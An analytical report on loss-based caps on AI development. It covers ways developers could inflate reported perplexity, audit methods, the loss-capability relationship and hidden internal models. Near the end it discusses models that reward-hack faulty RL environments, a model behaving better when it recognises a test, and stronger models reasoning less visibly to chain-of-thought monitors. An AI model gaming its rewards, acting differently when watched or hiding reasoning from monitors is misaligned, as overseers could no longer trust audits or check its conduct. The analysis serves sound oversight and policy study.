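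The gap also widened as the models improved. As general loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the shortfall in log odds grew by 0.22 for models that kept 30% of the signal and by 1.39 for models that kept none. If code behaves the same way, two companies' training mixtures could seem to make little difference among open reference models but a larger difference among leading models, for which nobody has reference points.

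Marosi and Antal could predict these effects in large models from small ones. For six skills in web text, they predicted when a model with 7 billion parameters would acquire each skill, with an average error of 0.058 nats of general loss. But they knew exactly how much of the training signal they had removed. Outsiders don't know how much code OpenAI and Anthropic use, or what kind.

### What developers would have to disclose

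Converting OpenAI's 0.732 into a score on Anthropic's code requires the curve for models trained on OpenAI's data. Open models trained on other data would give many different curves, with no way to tell which is closest to OpenAI's, so choosing a default would be risky. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on two large public collections, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when the models had equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they had equal loss on a set of 100 programming languages.

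The developers could narrow this down without publishing their data. OpenAI could train a few small models on its own data mixture and lend them to Anthropic, and each company would score them on its own private code. Anthropic could do the same in return. Model size has so little effect on the curve that the small models should follow roughly the same one as the large models. If a company's large model is familiar with the company's code because of its training data, small models trained on the same mixture would share some of that familiarity.

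This would cost little compared with a leading model's training run, but small models can reproduce passages they have memorized, and their strengths would give a competitor hints about the mixture. The companies would have to repeat the exchange whenever the mixture changed substantially. The extrapolation would also be very large, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their curves on training runs of 10²¹ operations, and a run of 10²⁶ is 100,000 times larger.

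A shared test would require much less from developers than this exchange, since none would have to lend a model to a competitor or reveal anything about its training data. A developer that refuses a shared test to protect its secrets would have even more reason to refuse the exchange.

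## How could a developer report a worse score without building a weaker model?

A shared test makes scores comparable only if every developer reports the lowest loss its model can reach. On an ordinary benchmark, the usual worry is that a developer has inflated its score by training on the questions or publishing only its best result. A cap gives developers a reason to report a worse score instead. If the minimum allowed loss is 0.70 and a new model's true loss is 0.69, the developer has to stop, but reporting a loss of 0.72 would let it continue.

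A worse score is also much easier to produce than a better one. A developer needs a better predictor to lower the loss on text the model has never seen, but can raise the loss just by running the test slightly badly. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model predicts well, as long as the test text was not in its training data. We can conclude less from a high score, which shows only that the model predicted poorly under the conditions of that test.

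Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people have to hit a target on it. 机器之心 points out, in its account of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, that this can happen without developers setting out to cheat. If two training methods lead to equally good products but one leaves the base model with a higher loss, a developer close to the limit has a reason to pick that one.

When a limit is set relative to a company's own starting score, inflating scores gives the company more room if the inflation begins after the baseline is fixed. Under the promise to stop at a 5% reduction, OpenAI would stop at 0.695. If its scoring method had always added 0.03 nats, its starting score would be too high as well, and the company would gain only about 0.002 nats of extra room. If the extra 0.03 appeared only after the company had fixed its baseline, the true loss could fall to 0.665. So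 the changes to watch are the ones a developer makes after it signs up. OpenAI and Anthropic published their present curves before any limit existed, so those curves are a useful record of how each company scored its models when it had no cap to avoid.

### How little it takes to move the average

The table gives four ways to raise a model's loss by 0.03 nats.

| Share of tokens affected | Extra loss on each of them | Probability given to the right token, compared with before |
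|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 nats | about 1/22,000 |
| 1% | 3 nats | about 1/20 |
| 10% | 0.3 nats | 74% |
| 100% | 0.03 nats | 97% |

A rise of 0.03 is about as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model. It equals about ten weeks of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's released models since February 2026, or 16 months at the slower pace of the preceding years. In the second row, 99% of the model's predictions are exactly as good as before.

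The model's confidence can also change its average loss, even if its ranking of the possible tokens stays the same. Suppose two tokens are plausible at each step, and the model's top-ranked token is right 90% of the time. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.90, its average loss is 0.33 nats. If it is overconfident and gives 0.99, its average loss is 0.47 nats. Software that always took the most likely token would write the same text in both cases.

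### The channels critics have described

The simplest example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which Ivanov described in a footnote on 30 November and Larsen and colleagues used two days later. Such a model gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on any text with a Z in it is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An infinite loss would fool nobody, but both sources expect subtler versions. Ivanov's estimate of how much a perplexity cap could slow progress among open models leaves out the question of artificially high scores.

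Kaplan's examples are closer to everyday practice. As 机器之心 reports them, each could make a base model's loss look worse without weakening the model produced by reinforcement learning.

A developer could skip the learning rate decay, or score its model before it. The learning rate sets how far the training algorithm moves the weights at each step, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining. Large steps keep the weights jumping around a good solution, while smaller steps let them settle into it, which lowers the loss. Without the decay, the developer would report a higher loss for a model that had learned nearly as much. If the decay lowers the loss by 0.03 nats, a model that would have finished at 0.69 scores 0.72. The developer can then start post-training from the same weights and let them settle during that stage.

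Another is to add a second goal to training. The algorithm then minimizes

L + λA

where L is the ordinary loss, A is the added objective and λ sets how much A counts. Unless the two goals agree perfectly, the algorithm gives up a little of L to improve A. Some added objectives are routine. Many large models send each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks, and developers often add a term that spreads the work evenly among them.

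A developer could also train for something other than next-token prediction. Kaplan mentions text diffusion, in which a model learns to restore a whole passage from a corrupted copy. Such a model does not directly produce the probability of each next token, and researchers usually report an upper bound on its loss, which can be higher than the true loss. Larsen and colleagues add multi-token prediction and masked prediction. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several tokens ahead, which uses some of its capacity for the later ones. In masked prediction, the model learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, and a model that is good at this may do poorly when it sees only the text on the left.

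Kaplan's last channel requires no change to the model. If the test text is formatted differently from the training text, the model makes worse predictions until it adjusts. A developer could cause this by not updating the test after its training format changed. Cutting the test files into short pieces would have a similar effect.

Kaplan also warns, according to 机器之心, that a developer could slip ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. The base model would already have been scored, so its score would not reflect this later training. A rule could close this gap by covering all next-token training, whenever it takes place, but developers have a legitimate reason to include some at that stage: to stop the model from forgetting what it learned in pretraining.

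### Distortion or design choice?

Most of these practices have legitimate uses, so finding one does not prove that a developer cheated. For example, Raschka has compared three pretraining recipes: one that lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, one that holds it steady and then drops it near the end, and one that never lowers it but averages several checkpoints. A developer might prefer a constant rate because it allows them to extend the run without choosing its length in advance. A single checkpoint from that run would normally have a higher loss than a model averaged from several, and the developer could truthfully report either result.

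Don't Worry About the Vase argues more generally that perplexity is hard to regulate because different training regimens and datasets give different scores across model families. Larsen and colleagues go further, saying it may be "genuinely quite unclear" what counts as gaming. They ask how an auditor should judge a company that changes its tokenizer in some odd way, or adds a dataset that happens to worsen its perplexity. A company might add such a dataset because it improves the finished assistant.

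Someone with access to internal records could find some evidence of motive. It would be suspicious if a practice began just after the limit took effect, or if small-scale experiments had shown no benefit from it except a higher loss. It would be more suspicious if the company kept a second, lower loss figure for its own use. But proving motive is slow, and a developer can drift towards convenient choices without anyone recording why. A workable rule would specify how to train and score the model for the official test, so that the auditor only has to check whether the developer complied.

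### What a worse score costs

Kaplan's main argument is that a developer gives up nothing if it can raise the pretraining loss and keep the finished model as good as before. Customers, and in effect the company's own staff, buy a model to solve their problems, not for its low pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes him as concluding that a developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

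In Kaplan's view, a capability score is harder to understate than perplexity. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks that resemble the work customers want done. To get a lower score, a developer must either make its product worse and lose sales, or file a false report, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

A developer could also report a worse capability score without building a weaker model, though less easily than a worse perplexity score. A capability score depends on how the tester runs the model, including how long it may reason and which tools it has. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude in its best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public one. A developer could report results from a modest configuration without making a false statement or damaging its product. The main safeguard is that outsiders can rerun the benchmarks on a released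 model. They can't do that with a model a company uses only internally, and they can't remeasure the loss of a closed base model either.

Developers can use the loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, as Kaplan notes, so a company that distorted its only loss measurement would lose that forecast and find it harder to tell whether a new method worked. It would probably keep an accurate measurement too, but then its records would contain two losses for the same model, and its researchers would know about both. That is a risk for a company planning deliberate fraud, but it does little to discourage one that skips the decay and reports the result.

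An evaluator could measure how far a developer could raise its reported loss without weakening the finished model. The evaluator would train pairs of small models that differed in one choice, such as whether the learning rate decayed, then put both through the same post-training and compare them. If the finished models were equally good but their base losses differed by 0.05 nats, Kaplan's argument would be decisive against a limit that relied on unadjusted scores. If the difference were only 0.005 nats, an ordinary safety margin would cover it.

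Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers limits on computing power, commented on Davidmanheim's post that it must be easy to raise perplexity while "only trivially" hurting the capabilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to distort than most plausible metrics, but conceded that deliberately sabotaging it on a given dataset would be trivial. This suggests that keeping the test text secret would be a partial defence. A developer that has never seen the text cannot target it and would have to worsen prediction on text in general, with more risk to the product. Secrecy does not help against skipped learning-rate decay, which raises the loss on nearly any text.

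Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, since it is at least a concrete number. They expect that people would most likely notice egregious gaming, and that the standard could then improve. This is plausible for the letter Z and similar cases, but the fix for a smaller distortion could come too late. If 0.03 nats is worth ten weeks, and the companies need six months to notice a loophole and agree on new wording, the developer that found it will have used up its advantage before the standard changes. That developer would also have a say in the new wording.

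### Reading the code and the data

Larsen and colleagues see two options: trust the companies' good faith, or bring in competent technical auditors. The auditors would start by reading the pretraining algorithms and checking the datasets for anything strange.

Reading the code should reveal an added objective, an unusual tokenizer or a learning rate that never falls, because the code has to specify each of these. Nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data, but simple counts can reveal a lot about it. For example, a frequency table will show if the letter Z makes up a normal share of the raw text but almost none of the filtered text.

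An auditor's review is least effective when a choice looks ordinary. The auditor can see that a company changed its data mixture, but would have to train small models with and without the change to learn how it affected the loss. The company's explanation for the change may well be true. Omissions, such as a test format that no longer matches the training format, are also easy to miss because they leave no suspicious line of code.

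### Training a little more, then scoring again

The auditors' second tool is further training that tries to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Learning to predict code as well as a leading model takes an enormous training run, but a model that already has the rest of the knowledge needs very little training to learn that the letter Z exists or that files now begin with a different header.

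The auditor would briefly train a copy of the base model on ordinary text, using the standard next-token objective and a falling learning rate, and then score it again. Any model may improve somewhat, so the auditor needs a baseline. Suppose the same procedure lowers the loss of several trusted reference models by about 0.01. Developer A's model goes from 0.73 to 0.72, which is normal. Developer B's goes from 0.73 to 0.68, so its first score understated the model's ability. If the rules prohibit a loss below 0.70, B's model breaks them, whether B meant to mislead anyone or had an honest reason for its training recipe. Using the second score for every developer would avoid much of the argument about motive.

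The computation is small compared with a large training run. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so training a model with a trillion active parameters on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. Some corrections need no training at all. For example, if a model is overconfident in the same way on every prediction, the tester can remove the overconfidence by rescaling the model's raw output scores by a single number.

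A brief pass may not be enough. Developers often spend a tenth of a run or more on the decay, so a billion tokens might recover only part of the improvement it would have brought. Averaging the developer's saved checkpoints could recover more, if the developer kept them. Models trained for a different objective are a harder problem. Converting a text-diffusion model into a next-token predictor takes substantial training, and the auditor would have to decide how much of the final score came from the original model. Larsen and colleagues also worry about datasets that worsen perplexity in ways that further training cannot easily undo. The second score would then be as misleading as the first, and the auditor would be unable to tell.

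If the pass works, the auditor will also have made a model that is over the limit, so the rules would have to specify who holds that copy and when they delete it.

### Looking behind the average

Auditors can also look for distortion in the test results if they receive the loss on every token, not just the mean. The most informative comparison is a token-by-token one between a new model and an older one from the same developer.

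Suppose a new model's loss is 0.03 nats lower than its predecessor's on 99% of tokens and 2.97 nats higher on the remaining 1%. The average loss is unchanged, so the developer appears to have made no progress, but the median change is a fall of 0.03 nats. When the median improves and the mean does not, a small group of tokens has become much harder for the model to predict, and an auditor can list them. If they all contain the letter Z, the auditor can conclude that the developer deliberately worsened the model's predictions on those tokens.

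The median is useful as a warning sign, but it is not a better score than the mean. Models already predict most tokens in a program with near certainty, so much of their real progress comes from the difficult minority, and the median may hardly move when a model improves. The median also misses a distortion that affects every token a little. In the last row of the table, for example, the mean and the median rise together, as they would if the model were weaker.

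Comparing losses across kinds of text would reveal a different case, in which a developer's loss stops falling on code but continues to fall on prose and mathematics. That pattern would need an explanation specific to code. Ivanov found strong correlations between mixtures of text, which provide a rough baseline for the comparison.

The gaps would have to be fairly large to mean much. A distortion of 0.03 nats is about 4% of OpenAI's current loss, and honest differences in training data can easily shift the loss on one kind of text relative to another by that much. A developer that trained on less code to make room for medical papers would produce the same pattern as one that deliberately worsened its code score. A model that never had its learning rate lowered would probably score somewhat worse on everything, in roughly the usual proportions, so a comparison across domains would not reveal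 the problem.

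## Do equal scores mean equally capable models?

Suppose all of these measurement problems were solved, and two companies reported the same audited loss for their best base models on the same text. A cap would treat the companies identically, which is fair only if their finished models are about equally capable. Published scores suggest that they often would not be. Loss is measured before post-training, which adds a great deal of ability, and some companies have been better at post-training than others.

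### How the capability index works

Comparing loss with ability requires a measure of ability that covers both weak and strong models. A single benchmark won't do, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method also used to compare students who sat different exams. In a common version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

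score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If s is 0.1 and the benchmark's difficulty is 140, a model with a capability of 130 would score about 27%, and a model with a capability of 150 would score about 73%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this works even when each model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version, the AECI, combines outside benchmarks with the company's own.

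The units are set by convention, so a 10-point gain at 130 does not necessarily represent as much progress as a 10-point gain at 170. The order of two models is more meaningful than the exact gap between their scores.

### Models that share a loss

Kaplan published AECI scores alongside the losses. The table gives both for seven older models, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss of its base model | AECI | Cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's code |
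|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | stopped |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's code) | 130 | not comparable |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's code) | 132.9 | not comparable |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's code) | 140.5 | not comparable |

A cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, so almost any cap on Anthropic's code would have stopped all of them or none, even though their capability scores span more than 10 points.

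The models o1 and o3 gained their extra ability from reinforcement learning, which taught them to write out long reasoning before answering. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges in its essay that this reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A developer can therefore add 15 or 20 points of capability without changing the perplexity score that the cap limits.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 makes loss look a little less predictive of capability than it is, though, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. GPT-4o wasn't either, and GPT-4.5 beats it by 10 points, as its lower loss would suggest. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5's base model the same reinforcement learning as o3, the resulting model might well have been stronger than o3, and a cap of 0.89 would have prevented it. The AECI may also exaggerate o3's lead, since many benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable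 answers, such as mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

Loss has been a better guide to Anthropic's models in 2026.

| Model | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
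| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These seven models form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scores higher than the August internal model despite a higher loss. A cap of 0.240 would have allowed Opus 5.5 and blocked the weaker August model. But all seven models come from one company within about six months, so their post-training had little time to diverge. Comparing models from two companies with different methods would probably produce more exceptions.

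### How much of capability does loss explain?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues made an influential case for loss as a measure of capability. They compared about 30 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed text better, with a correlation of about 0.95. Their study focused on base models and came before reasoning models were common, so it could not show how much ability post-training would later add at the same loss.

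Ivanov tested this in November 2026 on 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. He fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's ECI from its base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer, and its release date:

ECI = a − b × loss + c × date

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI among these models. The coefficient c is 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models had the same loss and one came out a year later, the newer one would typically score about 7 points higher. For comparison, Anthropic's November internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the index.

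The best open reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov then divided 6.9 by this rate and got 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models follow the same pattern, a loss cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, particularly under a cap. Developers could then improve their models only through post-training and longer reasoning, so they would have more reason to invest in both, and capability at a fixed loss could rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

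Even two base models with the same loss may differ in ability, because they learned from different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They ruled out comparing the models by loss on a fixed dataset, because the training data varied, and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models follow the same pattern, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which also make loss harder to interpret.

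Pachocki's record of new abilities appearing as the loss fell has a similar problem. OpenAI had also spent several years improving its post-training by the time its models reached a loss of 0.76 and began to solve open mathematical problems. Readers cannot tell from the record whether the same base model would have solved those problems with the post-training of 2024.

Loss has an advantage over capability indices because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the ECI describes a finished model. According to 机器之心, Pachocki considers this important because reinforcement learning may be risky. A sharp fall in loss could also be a sign of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

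### Two accelerations at different times

Improvement in capability sped up before improvement in loss, which should not happen if loss determined capability. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. In another analysis, it found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

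OpenAI's loss barely changed during those years, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3's base model two years later. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it in pretraining. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

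In 2026 the pattern reversed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss in METR's analysis of 24 November. According to 机器之心, the ECI showed no matching acceleration.

The AECI scores give a rough idea of the mismatch. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose 10 points with a fall of 0.028 nats. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 nats from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points, even without any progress in post-training. The score actually rose 27 points, from 149 to 176.4. One pair of models is a weak basis for a conversion rate, but the example shows how badly a rate from 2025 could predict capability in 2026.

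The sudden fall in loss may have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once. gw considers the catch-up explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it in the report. It would explain why the loss fell so quickly, but not why capability scores did not rise to match.

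METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, reported by Techkoll, could explain that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new base model raises the share of problems solved without any written reasoning from 40% to 60%, but the share solved with long reasoning only from 85% to 88%. A capability score that lets models reason at length would not reflect most of this improvement.

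Companies may also have adopted the same methods at different times. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether the later acceleration was simply Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning after OpenAI had. If so, a common loss cap during the intervening year would have allowed OpenAI to build more capable models than Anthropic.

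### A low loss with a wrong answer

Loss and ability can diverge for reasons other than post-training. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a Google DeepMind paper from January 2026, proves that a model can have a loss close to zero on a text and still get the answer wrong. The proof uses a simple task in which the model has to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly.

Suppose a model correctly copies a string of 1,000 zeros and gives each one a probability of 0.999. The last zero is then changed to a one. In a long enough string, a single changed symbol has almost no effect on the model's predictions, so it writes 1,000 zeros again and gets the last symbol wrong. If it gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.001, its loss on that symbol is 6.9 nats. Its loss on each of the other 999 is only 0.001 nats, so its average loss is 0.008 nats, which is nearly perfect even though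 the copy is wrong.

The general result starts from an infinitely long string. Suppose that, however much of the string the model has to copy, it gives every correct symbol a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any small number ε and any sufficiently large length N, there is another string of length N that the model copies incorrectly, but on which its loss is below

−ln(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is completely certain of every symbol, γ is zero, and the loss on the incorrectly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

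The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, with a "compact" way of encoding each token's position. Most common encoding methods are compact. The proof also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol and that its probabilities never reach zero. If the model instead picks symbols at random according to their probabilities, failure is no longer certain, but it is still likely on long strings when the model is confident enough.

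The researchers tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of only zeros with strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two kinds moved closer together, but the probability of copying the final one correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its answer too early.

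The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common in real code, so it does not establish that two models with the same loss on millions of tokens will differ much in ability. It does show how an average can hide an important mistake. For instance, a single wrong character can break a long program yet barely change the loss. According to the paper, LongPPL, an alternative measure that averages over far fewer tokens, would not necessarily have this problem.

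The paper also analyses the effect of confidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its loss is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. A model with 99% confidence needs more than 89% accuracy to get a lower loss. At 88% accuracy, it answers more questions correctly than the first model but has a higher loss, 0.56, so a cap based on loss would leave its developer more room.

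To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers followed a model as it learned to tell whether strings contained an odd or even number of ones. The wrong version of the model had the better perplexity mainly when the test data differed from the training data. A shared test would have this problem to some degree, because it would resemble some developers' training data more than others'.

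### Would a cap lead to more reinforcement learning?

Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller, cheaper base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning. Two companies could then stop pretraining at the same loss, but their models could improve at very different speeds afterwards, depending on how good each company was at post-training.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build still smarter systems despite a limit on loss. They see this as a reason to add other limits, but not to reject the limit on loss.

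Kaplan is also concerned that the resulting models would be less safe. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which may include exploiting a mistake in how the score is calculated. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Kaplan says intensive training can magnify a flaw in just one of them, teaching a model to pursue the score instead of doing the task properly. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

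He supports the argument with automated alignment audits of four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. Lower audit scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest base model to strongest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by about 16% from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Kaplan interprets this to mean that a stronger base model applies the lessons of alignment training more reliably to new situations.

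Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested. Suppose Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 misbehave equally often when they do not suspect a test, but Fable 5.2 recognizes more of the tests and behaves well in them. Fable 5.2 would then score better on the audit even though it was no safer in ordinary use.

The audits also don't directly test Kaplan's main warning, which is about the amount of reinforcement learning, because they compare stronger and weaker base models. A more direct experiment would give several copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each copy. Researchers could then compare a small base model given a lot of reinforcement learning with a large one given little, choosing the amounts so that both had the same ECI. If the small model behaved worse, that would be much stronger evidence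 that a cap on pretraining alone makes models less safe.

### Stronger base models may reason less visibly

OpenAI's main concern is that a stronger base model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to check. A weaker base model with more reinforcement learning may have to write out more of its steps, so a loss cap could help keep AI systems easier to monitor.

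Kaplan accepts that there is evidence for this, according to 机器之心. OpenAI has found that its models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. It has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to.

Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and he considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. A stronger monitor would help judge what a model does, such as the commands it runs or the files it changes. It would help less with reasoning that the model never writes down, because the monitor would have no text to read.

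OpenAI could make this trade-off easier to judge by publishing each model's loss and the share of tasks it completes without a chain of thought. If that share rose sharply below a certain loss, developers would have a specific reason to set a cap just above that loss. If the share rose gradually, they would still have to decide how much hidden reasoning was acceptable.

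## Who could check a reported score, and what would they need to see?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses for models that nobody outside the two companies can run. Trusting those numbers is reasonable while little depends on them. But under a cap, a company's reported loss would determine whether it could keep training, and its rivals would want somebody to check it.

Suppose a company reports that its best model has a loss of 0.71 on a shared test, just above a limit of 0.70. The company is making four claims, and each needs different evidence.

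| Claim | What an outsider has to see |
|---|---|
| The company calculated the score correctly | The test text, and the probability the model gave to each token |
| The score belongs to the model named | The model's weights, and the test running on them |
| The test text was not in the training data | The training data and the code that selects it, or proof that the text stayed secret until training ended |
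| The company has no stronger model | A complete register of training runs, and records of how the company used its computing power |

### The arithmetic, the model and the data

Checking the arithmetic is easy. The probabilities from a test of 25 million tokens, one per token, fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. The checker adds up the losses, divides by the number of bytes, and confirms that no test file is missing. Companies can make mistakes at this stage without meaning to mislead anyone. METR (2026), reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

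A file of probabilities does not show which model produced them. A company close to the limit could run the test on a copy of the model saved three weeks before training ended. Every number would be genuine, but the loss would be higher than the final model's. To rule this out, the checker has to load the final weights and run the test, or watch the company's staff do it. The checker can also record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the company later releases a product, its training logs should show that post-training started from weights with the same fingerprint.

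Searching the training data for the test text requires more access, since the data is among a developer's most valuable secrets. The checker can avoid the search by withholding the test text until the developer provides a fingerprint of its finished model. The model then cannot have trained on the text unless it was also available somewhere else. Each new model would need new text or a test that never leaves the checker's hands.

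Contamination brings a company closer to a cap, so companies would be more likely to claim it than to hide it. A company with a score of 0.69 might argue that its model had memorized some of the test and that its true loss was 0.71. If memorized passages have a loss of 0.05 and the rest of the test has a loss of 0.71, about 3% of the test would have to be memorized to produce that difference. In a 25-million-token test, that is over 700,000 tokens, which the company should be able to identify in its training data.

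### Models that outsiders have not heard of

Establishing that a company has no stronger model is much harder than the other checks, which start with something the company provides, because the checker has to search for a model the company may not have disclosed.

Both companies have internal models with a lower loss than their products, and outsiders know about these models only because the companies chose to mention them. A company could truthfully report the loss of its best released model while having an internal model well past the limit.

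Leaving out internal models also changes the apparent pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same speed. The internal models' scores make that argument untenable and helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9.

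A search would naturally start with a register of training runs. For each run, the company would record the start date, the planned computation, the training objective, and the fingerprints of the saved weights. The register would also have to cover further training of older models, because this can take a listed model past the limit without a new run.

To find runs missing from the register, the checker would compare it with the total work done by the company's chips. The comparison would have to be very accurate. Suppose a company has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days they perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, most of them for customers, reinforcement learning and small experiments. A pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations is about 3% of that total, and one of 2 × 10²⁵ is about 0.6%. Someone could hide either run by labelling it as something else,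 unless the records showed what each group of chips was doing.

A register that covered only training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more would miss important models. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation, or how a lab uses its computing power, as one of three measurements the public should be able to follow, and includes a snapshot from the company. Compute shares for broad categories won't expose one mislabelled run, but an evaluator who can see the underlying records might find it.

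The checker could also interview staff, since it is hard to hide a model from someone who works alongside the people using it. But only a small team may know about a base model fresh from pretraining, so the checker should interview that team in particular. A written statement from the head of pretraining that the register is complete would also help, especially if a false statement carried a penalty.

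### When to score a model

Loss falls throughout pretraining, so a model that exceeds a limit will do so during training. If the checker scores only finished products, the company may have been using the model for months before the check.

Outside reviews can be slow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after that date. At the 2026 pace of OpenAI's released models, loss falls by about 0.048 nats in 16 weeks. OpenAI's best internal model is 0.032 nats above the 0.70 limit, so a company could pass the limit during a similar delay.

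Scoring the model at regular points during training is better, but the scores can still be falsely reassuring. The table shows an invented run with a limit of 0.70, in which the learning rate stays constant until the last tenth and then falls.

| Share of the run completed | Loss |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.772 |
| 50% | 0.743 |
| 75% | 0.729 |
| 90% | 0.723 |
| 100% | 0.690 |

The model's score falls below the limit in the last few percent of the run, when reducing the learning rate lowers the score by another 0.03. Extending the curve from the first four scores would miss this drop and predict a final score of about 0.72, which is above the limit.

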